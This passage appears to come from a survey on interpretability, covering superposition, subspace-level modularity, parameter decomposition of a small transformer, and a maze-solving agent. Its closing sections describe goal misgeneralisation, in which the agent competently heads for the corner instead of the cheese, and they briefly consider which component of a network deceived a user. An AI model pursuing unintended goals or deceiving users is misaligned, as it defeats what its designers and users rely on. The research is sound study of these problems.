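The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and worked out when to expect it.

The activations of two units are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the activations of n units are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A feature with its own unit lies along one of the axes, but a feature can lie along any other direction too. Two features fit into a plane at right angles. Three must overlap, and if they are equally important the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

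feature 1: (1, 0), feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87), feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87).

The first unit takes part in all three features, so it is polysemantic. To store a feature, the network adds its direction to the state of the two units. To read a feature, it multiplies the state by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the state is (1, 0) and the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which give the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each feature appears at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference.

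Interference is worth accepting if features are rare. Suppose each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. A network that stores all three then has an average squared error, summed over the features, of about 0.004. A network that stores only two and always guesses the average for the third has an error of about 0.048, twelve times as much. If each feature were present more than a third of the time, storing only two would be better.

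In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present, and added more along overlapping directions when the features were rare. Networks that never turned negative numbers into zero did not store extra features, because nothing removed the interference between overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but doubted that the neat geometry of the small networks would. They also noted that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where the features are more specific and so rarer.

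Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, still regard interference as a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general, not just on one example.

### Distributed, superposed and non-modular

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue against the widespread view that if most units serve several functions, removing any group of units should harm several functions at once. They point out that this view confuses different properties. A function is distributed if many units carry its signal, and features are in superposition if there are more of them than dimensions. Neither property determines whether a network is functionally modular.

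A function can be distributed just because its direction does not line up with any unit. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this case trivial and sets it aside, because rotating a set of directions does not change how they relate to one another. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example of units that look polysemantic without any superposition. A small network can multiply x and y by using the fact that

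xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Its units then respond to both x and y, although the network has four units and only two quantities to represent. Polysemantic units can also arise by chance during training. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more neurons than features.

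Superposition does not rule out modules either. A layer could store 100 grammar features in 40 dimensions and 100 arithmetic features in 40 others, with every grammar direction at right angles to every arithmetic direction. The grammar features would then interfere with one another but not with the arithmetic features. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, features often formed pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. These groups lay at right angles to one another, so features in different groups did not interfere. In a large network, the groups might not match functions of interest like grammar or arithmetic.

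### Removing a unit and removing a direction

A network with two units is enough to show how functions can be separable when units are not. Suppose function A stores its signal a along the direction (1, 1), and function B stores its signal b along (1, −1). The state of the two units is then

a(1, 1) + b(1, −1) = (a + b, a − b).

The network recovers a as half the sum of the two activations and b as half their difference. If a is 4 and b is 2, the activations are 6 and 2.

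Setting the second unit to zero changes the state to (6, 0), and the values read for A and B both become 3. For any a and b, both values become (a + b)/2, so each function keeps half of its own signal and picks up half of the other's. Setting the first unit to zero instead gives (a − b)/2 for A and (b − a)/2 for B, which is no more selective. Someone who tested only individual units would conclude that A and B are inseparable.

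Deleting B's direction replaces both activations with their average, which gives (4, 4). A still reads 4, and B reads 0. Deleting A's direction instead leaves (2, −2), from which A reads 0 and B reads 2. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though each unit carries both signals. A set of directions like these spans a subspace. If subspaces can be separable parts, a subagent would not have to consist of particular neurons, and deleting it would require knowing its directions.

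### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turn this into a test. They multiply a layer's state h by a square matrix Q and split the result into three blocks of coordinates:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block should serve function A, the second function B, and the third holds everything else. They distinguish three levels of modularity by how much freedom Q has:

- At the unit level, Q may only reorder the units, so each function needs its own neurons.
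- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the activation space, which is enough for the two-unit example.
- At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix, subject to a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

The linear level matters when the directions of two functions are not at right angles. Suppose A lies along (1, 0) and B along (1, 1). Signals of 4 for A and 2 for B again give the state (6, 2), but now the network recovers B's signal from the second unit and A's from the first unit minus the second. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so if it assigns (1, 0) to A, it must assign (0, 1) to B. Deleting B's axis then leaves (6, 0), which gives a signal of 6 for A instead of 4. With slanted axes, the state can be written as 4(1, 0) + 2(1, 1), and deleting the second term leaves (4, 0), which gives 4 for A and 0 for B.

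#### Learning the transformation

For networks trained on explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readers. One must produce the correct output for task A from z_A alone, and the other must do the same for task B from z_B. The objective rewards each subspace for being sufficient for its own task but does not penalise it for containing information about the other task.

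They then run the whole network on new trials. At every time step they transform the state, set z_A or z_B to zero, transform the state back, and let the network continue. Let S₁ and S₂ be the accuracy each task loses when its own subspace is gone, and C₁ and C₂ the accuracy it loses when the other task's subspace is gone. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

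The index compares the smaller of the two intended losses with the larger of the two unintended ones, so one good result cannot make up for a bad one.

Saha and colleagues computed it for ten recurrent networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour and have to report one of them, depending on a cue. Using the linear level, they got these average accuracies:

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion (%) | Accuracy on colour (%) |
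|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6 points, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Because guessing scores 50%, even perfect separation could hardly exceed 0.37. Reordering units and rotating the space both gave an index near zero for every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The two decisions therefore had separable directions, but these were not at right angles.

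### Positive and signed activations

The other recurrent networks each learned eleven tasks from a set that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Some used softplus, an activation function whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues had found groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues confirmed this by comparing how much each unit's activation varied during two tasks. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

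One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The table gives the double-dissociation index for this pair.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units, chosen by how much they vary | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of units in the tanh networks reached only 0.08, so choosing different neurons would not have helped. For softplus, the linear index is slightly lower than the orthogonal one. Every rotation is also a linear transformation, so the search for Q evidently does not always find the best answer. In these tasks a random direction would count as correct about 20% of the time, so the highest index one could expect is roughly 0.8. The softplus networks come close to that, and the tanh networks reach a little over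 half of it.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) had already concluded that tanh networks contain clusters of activity that do not line up with units. Their explanation is that computations that could disturb each other end up in perpendicular subspaces. If activations can only be positive and training also keeps them small, using different units is the way to do this with the smallest activations. Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which limits on activations and weights make units specialise, relies on the same two conditions.

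Driscoll and colleagues also found that the separable parts of such networks often perform only part of a task. For several tasks that required remembering a direction, the networks stored it in the same ring of stable states. When the researchers switched off one cluster of units in a softplus network, performance fell only on the tasks with a delayed response. Even much larger networks without noise shared mechanisms in this way. By contrast, the feedforward and recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues tended to learn addition twice when the two sums had separate inputs and outputs. Sharing may have come more easily in Driscoll and colleagues' networks because all their tasks use the same inputs and outputs, apart from a signal that identifies the task.

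### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied their method to existing vision and language models. They took 800 photographs and redrew each in the styles of 800 paintings. Training then adjusted Q so that pictures with the same content lay close together in one subspace and pictures with the same style lay close together in another.

To test the result on new pictures, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace and counted how many shared its style. The style ratio is the average of these counts divided by the same average for neighbours in the content subspace. The content ratio is calculated the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

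| Transformation | Swin-Base, style | Swin-Base, content | ResNet-50, style | ResNet-50, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Orthogonal | 7.23 | 2.56 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Linear | 16.08 | 5.26 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Most of the other vision models gave results similar to those of Swin-Base, which is a transformer. The ResNets were the exception and showed hardly any separation at any level.

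For language models, the two properties were syntax and meaning. A sentence's partners in syntax shared its grammatical template but used different words, and its partners in meaning were paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, Saha and colleagues measured the intended subspace's advantage in finding the right partner, as a share of its own accuracy. This advantage was zero for both properties with reordered units, 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning with rotation, and 0.95 and 0.79 with the linear transformation.

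It is less clear that these subspaces represent syntax and meaning as such. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, and their sample sentences for one template all contain "through", "their" and "when". A subspace that mainly recorded small grammatical words, and another that recorded the remaining vocabulary, might do well on this test.

#### Information that a network does not use

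More importantly, Saha and colleagues performed ablations only on the recurrent networks. Their vision and language results rest on retrieval, which tests whether a subspace contains information, not whether the network uses it. Their own results show that the two can differ. In the networks that judged motion and colour, they found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence fairly well (R² = 0.77, where 1 is perfect). Removing it changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on that direction even though it contained the information.

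The retrieval test may require little more than linearly readable information. If one linear readout gives a picture's content whatever its style, and another gives its style whatever its content, a linear transformation can put the two outputs into separate coordinates. It can also magnify faint signals. Some of the learned transformations stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so a trace of style that later layers don't use could dominate the distances between pictures.

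Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace from a vision model and testing whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge texture. Until someone runs this experiment, the vision and language results do not establish functional modularity. For language models, the evidence from ablating neurons is stronger in this respect, because Han and colleagues measured what the models could no longer do.

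### Whether the method creates the separation it finds

A sufficiently flexible transformation might separate any two functions in any network, in which case a positive result would mean nothing. Saha and colleagues report several controls:

1. For each of the ten networks that judged motion and colour, they tried 100 random transformations that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned one but in different directions. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned transformations.
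2. They trained new transformations after shuffling the correct answers. The index was 0.010.
3. They shuffled the labels for style and content in the vision experiment. Both ratios stayed near 1.
4. They tried to separate tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.
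5. They tried to separate which handwritten digit a picture shows from its exact content. The attempt failed, as it had to, because the exact content determines the digit.

The first two controls show that the selective damage depends on finding particular directions, which requires the right answers to learn from. The fourth is the most useful check against false positives, because the researchers picked the best result from all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried and still found almost no separation. The linear figures of 0.70 and 0.47 for the unrelated tasks are also the best from such a search, so they probably overstate the separation somewhat.

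Tasks 4 and 5 overlap by definition, so their failure does not show how the method would handle two unrelated functions that a network processes with the same machinery. One could build such a network deliberately and check whether the index stays near zero. The vision controls also lack an untrained network. A network with random weights may preserve enough of the picture for style and content to remain readable. If it passed the retrieval test, the test would be measuring properties of the pictures more than anything the network had learned.

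For the recurrent networks, then, the evidence for separable subspaces is good, though it concerns networks of 256 units.

### How many functions fit at once

Saha and colleagues separate two functions at a time, and leave it open whether the method extends to more. The dimensions of independent subspaces cannot add up to more than those of the activation space. For motion and colour, separation stopped improving at about 15 to 20 dimensions for each function, and a space of 256 dimensions has room for 17 subspaces of 15 dimensions. In the vision models, the functions remained separable as long as neither subspace took up more than about 40% of the dimensions. If every function needed a tenth of the space, at most ten functions could have independent subspaces.

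Every pair of functions can be separable even when the whole set is not. For example, any two of the three directions at 120 degrees can serve as slanted axes for the plane, so one can delete feature 1 and leave feature 2 exactly as it was, and the same goes for every other pair. But with features 1 and 2 as axes, the direction of feature 3 is (−1, −1), so deleting the feature 1 coordinate cuts the reading of feature 3 from 1 to 0.5. Testing only features 1 and 2 would show a perfect double dissociation and miss this damage. In a large language model with thousands of features and functions, deleting one could damage many others that nobody has tested.

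Two functions with separate subspaces can still rely on something in common. When Saha and colleagues removed everything outside the motion and colour subspaces, accuracy fell from 87% to about 72% on both tasks. Anyone proposing that the motion subspace was a subagent would have to decide whether the subagent included this shared remainder.

A network may also hold more functions than its dimensions would otherwise allow if it rarely uses many of them at once. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many networks in a single set of weights and could retrieve each one. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* sketches a mathematical construction for packing many small networks into a large one. The number that fits depends on the small networks' total number of weights, not their number of neurons. The original calculation for networks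 with several layers was wrong because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* presents a corrected construction.

*Rotations in superposition* tests the idea by setting the weights of an MLP by hand, so that T small networks with d neurons per layer share a large one with D neurons per layer. The construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. Without sharing neurons, D/d small networks would fit side by side, and the construction can hold more than that only if D is more than about 250 times d. The test networks were too small to allow much superposition. In a wide enough network, each neuron could serve many functions, and those functions could overlap in activation space. This is one reason to look for separate mechanisms in the weights instead.

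## Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

If the weights do a network's computing, as Csordás and colleagues argued, they are a natural place to look for working parts. A network also does not seem to use all its weights on every input, since some respond only to a direction in activation space along which the current input has no activation, and others feed a unit whose activation is zero. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. They would not call a network modular if it used all its parts equally on every input, and they write that "without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". Their method therefore assumes some functional modularity, and the only way to judge how much a network has is by how well the decomposition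 works.

The masks of Csordás and colleagues keep or delete each weight as a whole, so they cannot separate the contributions of two mechanisms to the same weight. For example, a weight of 3 might be the sum of 2 from one mechanism and 1 from another. Parameter decomposition can split such a weight. It writes the network's full list of weights as a sum of several lists of the same length, called parameter components, and treats each component as a candidate mechanism.

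### Four requirements

Any list of numbers is the sum of other lists in endlessly many ways, so the method needs rules for choosing among them. Bushnaq and colleagues use four:

1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. On any input, the output depends on as few components as possible.
3. One can remove the remaining components, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
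4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without a demand for simplicity, the whole network would count as a single component. The rule about combinations excludes a less obvious false solution. Suppose someone made a separate component for every training text, each able to reproduce the network's output on its own text, and added a leftover component so that they all summed to the network's weights. Only one component would matter for each text, but the collection would be a lookup table with no information about how the network computes. The rule excludes it because putting back some of the components made for other texts would change the output on a given text.

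Removing components together can also hide what each one does. If one component adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both therefore count as important under the rule about combinations.

### From whole components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced the idea in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was as large as the whole network, so storing 100 components took as much memory as 100 copies of the network. The researcher also had to decide beforehand how many components each input should use, and the method picked them using gradients, which are often a poor guide to what the output depends on. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the earlier method found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings,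 even in toy networks.

Their replacement splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, v and u, so that the entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. If x is the list of incoming activations, the matrix produces

(v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ) × u.

The subcomponent measures how far x points along v and adds that much of u to the next layer. *Weights Read and Write Features*, a later paper on the same approach, calls v the direction a component reads and u the direction it writes. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with about 2.4 million for the whole matrix.

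The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), which doubles two activations, is the sum of two rank-one matrices, one with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input (3, 3), the first produces (6, 6) and the second produces (0, 0), so only the first matters. For the input (3, −3), only the second matters, because the first produces (0, 0). The method can split a matrix into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so it can also represent mechanisms in superposition.

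#### Random ablations

To find out which subcomponents matter, the stochastic method trains a second network that predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole, and one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Training penalises any difference between the altered network's output and the original output, but it also penalises high values of g. The importance of a subcomponent therefore stays high only where removing it would change the output.

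The 2025 paper applied this only to toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then tried it on the smallest version of GPT-2, using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer were active only on parts of Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions that belonged to one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport but did not affect the other athlete's, which is a double dissociation between the two facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed the link from Woods to golf but not the link from golf to Woods. Christensen and Smith warn that their evaluation is qualitative and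 covers only small models.

#### Why the ablations are adversarial

Nobody can test every combination of partial removals, and random ones can miss the harmful ones. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each shift the score of a word slightly, half of them by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Together, the shifts cancel. Multiplying each by a random number between 0 and 1 usually leaves a total shift below 0.6, but removing exactly the 50 with negative shifts leaves a total of 5.

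Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random ablations alone, some combinations of ablations made the network's output worse than random. Their adversarial version therefore also searches for the worst combination. It repeatedly adjusts the numbers r to increase the error, and training then reduces the error for the combination found by the search.

The search can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, many idle mechanisms each contribute a little noise, as in the example, and a search that can choose a new combination for every text could always find one whose noise adds up in one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same combination for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. This exposes flaws that affect many inputs rather than chance errors on single ones.

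They also found that rank-one subcomponents are not always simple. Some took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along v and another when it pointed the opposite way. To discourage this, they added a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent active half the time than for two that are each active a quarter of the time.

### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

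Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a transformer with four blocks and 67 million weights. They split up 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights. The other weights convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, the output at one token position depends on 205 of the subcomponents used, or 2.1%.

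When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as much room for parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. The number of parts a method finds usually depends on the researcher's choices, as with the groups of neurons that Yu and colleagues built. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, transcoders, which replace a transformer's MLPs with much wider networks whose units are easier to interpret, split their features into ever narrower ones when given more room.

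The decomposition is only approximately faithful. With only the subcomponents that the method marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. When the others are partially ablated at random instead of removed, the figure is 27%. The worst-case search does more damage the longer it runs. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the damage by a divergence that is 0 if the model's probabilities are unchanged, and it was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review from September 2026, therefore judges that the method only partially meets the requirement about combinations.

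#### Functions spread over attention heads

Each attention layer in this model consists of six heads that work in parallel. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and two other matrices determine what information it moves from those tokens. Researchers have often treated heads as the natural parts of an attention layer. Many language models, for example, have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one.

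This model also has a supposed previous token head, in its second layer, but other heads share the behaviour. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no noticeable effect. The supposed previous token head also does other things, since it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The same query subcomponent, paired with a different key subcomponent, makes most heads attend to punctuation and line breaks further back.

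Other functions are more concentrated. A query subcomponent for verbs like "is" and "seems" works with a key subcomponent for "it" to detect phrases such as "it is", mainly in one head and less in another. The pair sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. No query or key subcomponent in the layer lies entirely in one head, so removing a single head to eliminate one of these functions would usually leave some of it behind and damage others.

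#### Predicting a pronoun

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction by training new importance values for this word alone. With the worst-case search, 150 subcomponents remained. The strongest links among them form two pathways. One uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". Removing a subcomponent at the end of this pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

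Without the worst-case search, only six subcomponents remained, in nearly the same two pathways. The table gives the probability of "her" when each set is kept, under three different treatments of the other subcomponents.

| Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed in the worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
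| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six are enough to produce the word, and with everything else removed they predict it more confidently than the whole model does. But they do not explain how the model arrives at it, because they cannot suppress the pathways that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research on circuits, which usually tests whether a small set of components can do a task by itself. If so, a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may be a small fraction of the mechanism behind it, and treating that circuit as a subagent would leave out most of the mechanism.

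The same analysis of "The prince lost" produced 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions among the 150 for the princess sentence. The six-part version for the prince sentence responds less specifically to gender and predicts "his" even for the princess. The model may treat the male pronoun as a default that other information has to override.

#### Closing a bracket

For the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the current position, partly through a general mechanism for attending to recent tokens. That information helps trigger a more specific query for opening brackets in the third layer. Two MLP subcomponents then promote ">". Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. With both removed,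 the model favoured other marks such as ")", so it still represented that something was open but no longer which opening mark it was.

The 158 subcomponents used to predict the bracket and the 150 used to predict "her" overlap, so they are not two separate modules. Both sets include a key subcomponent in the last layer that is active on almost every token. Removing it would probably impair both predictions and many others. The two functions therefore share general machinery, but each also has some specialised parts.

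#### Editing one subcomponent

A decomposition into real mechanisms should let people change one function without changing the others. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on the same character elsewhere. They replaced its vector u with the direction that raises the probability of the letter "o", so the model completed emoticons as surprised faces.

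Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with small trained corrections to the same matrix. A correction trained on only 10 examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. A correction trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. They call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The edit shows that a person can find some functions in the weights and adjust them directly, though ordinary training adjusted the behaviour more precisely when it had enough examples.

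### Parts too small to have goals

No single subcomponent in this decomposition could be a subagent. In the largest matrices, a subcomponent holds 3,840 numbers, about 0.014% of the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Its output always lies along the same line and scales with the input's component along v. Something that simple cannot adapt to changed circumstances the way pursuing a goal requires. Even choosing one pronoun involved about 150 subcomponents, so a subagent would have to be a large collection of them.

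Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for forming collections, which merges subcomponents that are often active together when this shortens a description of which parts the model uses on each token and what those parts contain. They rarely used it, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable without it. The groups in the bracket study are small. One has four subcomponents, which are active on opening brackets, opening quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

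This is weak evidence against larger modules, because nobody designed the grouping to find them. It considers only subcomponents that are active on the same token, so it would miss a mechanism whose parts work at different points in a text, and a goal that a model pursued over a whole conversation would probably depend on such a mechanism. The size of the groups also depends on a number α, which sets the cost of large groups and which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. For two subcomponents that are active equally often, merging pays off if

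α < p/(1 − p) × log₂(k)/2,

where p is the probability that one is active when the other is, and k is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, they merge if p is above 13%. With α = 10, p has to exceed 60%. Someone who wanted to find big modules could find them by lowering α, without learning anything new about the network.

Researchers have also applied the method only to models thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, from July 2026, proposes to reduce computation by recovering only the mechanisms a model uses on chosen texts. This might suit a search for a suspected subagent if researchers already had texts on which it was active.

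### Whether there is one right division

The matrix that doubles two activations can be split in more than one natural way. The first split uses the two matrices above. A second uses one matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The inputs determine which split is better. If they always look like (3, 3) or (3, −3), the first split needs one part per input and the second needs two. If they always look like (3, 0) or (0, 3), the first needs two and the second needs one. If they point in all directions, almost every input needs both parts whichever split one uses, and any two directions at right angles meet the requirements equally well.

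Something similar may be true of real networks. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with different random starting values and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.52 for the directions v, 0.48 for the directions u and 0.28 for the complete rank-one matrices. The runs partly agree, since the matrices of untrained subcomponents scored only 0.01. But transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81 on a comparable measure. The number of parts is stable from run to run, but the parts themselves vary much more.

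Training may have stopped short of the best solution in some runs. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the explanation that a network may have many equally faithful sets of components. They doubt that a single correct decomposition has to exist, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. All versions of the method assume that mechanisms combine in the weights by simple addition, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Olah and colleagues question this.

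#### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Most networks have too many possible explanations to check them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check every explanation. These were small MLPs, one with two hidden layers of three units, trained on logical functions such as exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute exclusive or in different ways. It can check whether at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are, or it can check for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either.

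Méloux and colleagues tested two ways of explaining such a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then work out what each unit in it computes. Many circuits made no errors, and a given circuit had several consistent interpretations. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for groups of units that correspond to its intermediate steps. To check a match, researchers set those units to the values they have on another input and test whether the network's answer changes as it would under the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, each in several places.

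A stricter test than these would require that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, and it might rule out some of the competing explanations. The six subcomponents behind "her" would pass as a circuit but fail this stricter test. However, Méloux and colleagues did not study parameter decomposition, and the doubling matrix shows that even strict requirements can leave several possible answers.

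#### What this means for talk of "the" parts

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of the same thing because they answer different questions. But Méloux and colleagues held the question and the method fixed, so their explanations do compete. They discuss two responses, which are to look for stricter criteria or to accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do or lets people change it. The second is close to Dennett's view of goals, which treats the choice of description as a practical matter.

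Some claims about subagents need only one suitable decomposition, even if others are equally good. Someone who wants to delete a harmful function, for example, needs a decomposition in which that function has its own component. But a claim about which part of a network deceived a user can depend on the decomposition chosen. One decomposition might put the relevant weights into a single component, while an equally good one splits them between two components that also help produce honest answers. The claim that a particular component deceived the user would then be true only relative to the first decomposition. A count of the subagents in a network is also relative to a decomposition, unless every equally good decomposition gives the same number.

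## Attempts to divide reinforcement-learning agents into parts

It is easier to look for the components that belong to a goal in agents trained by reinforcement learning in small games than in models that predict text, which have no visible goal. Researchers can watch where an agent goes, move its target, and check which activations change. They have done this with a maze solver, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and a set of small navigating agents. The maze solver and the Sokoban agent were trained in the ordinary way, while the navigators were trained with a penalty that encourages modules.

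### A maze solver with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. The policy is a CNN with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put. In the training mazes, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the policy sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead. In some mazes it reaches neither.

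AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The agent also looks like a good candidate for dividing into two subagents, one that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. Mini and colleagues use "decision square" for the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is also the accuracy of always guessing "cheese". A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy on mazes not used to fit it. The distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese,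 and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The policy went for the cheese less often when any of these distances was larger. Leaving out the distance between cheese and corner lowered accuracy the most, to 75.9%.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues several goals, depending on the context. However, a single rule could produce the same results. The policy could follow whichever attraction is stronger, with the cheese attracting it less the further away it is and the corner attracting it by a constant amount. Its choices would then depend on the distances in the way the regression found, without separate parts for the two destinations. Behaviour alone is not enough to tell which description is correct.

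#### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The grid lines up with the maze, so one can view each channel as a rough picture of it. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 whose high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, they ran it in one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The policy therefore uses the channels to locate the cheese. The 60% of cases where the cheese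 was somewhere else but the action didn't change are ambiguous, since the policy may have had a second source for the true location or may have been heading for the corner anyway.

A control experiment makes the channels look less specialised. Mini and colleagues measured how much the swap changed the probabilities of all actions, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes, and repeated the measurement with 11 randomly chosen channels.

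| Channels replaced | Average change, cheese in the same place (%) | Average change, cheese in a random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60 | 0.54 |

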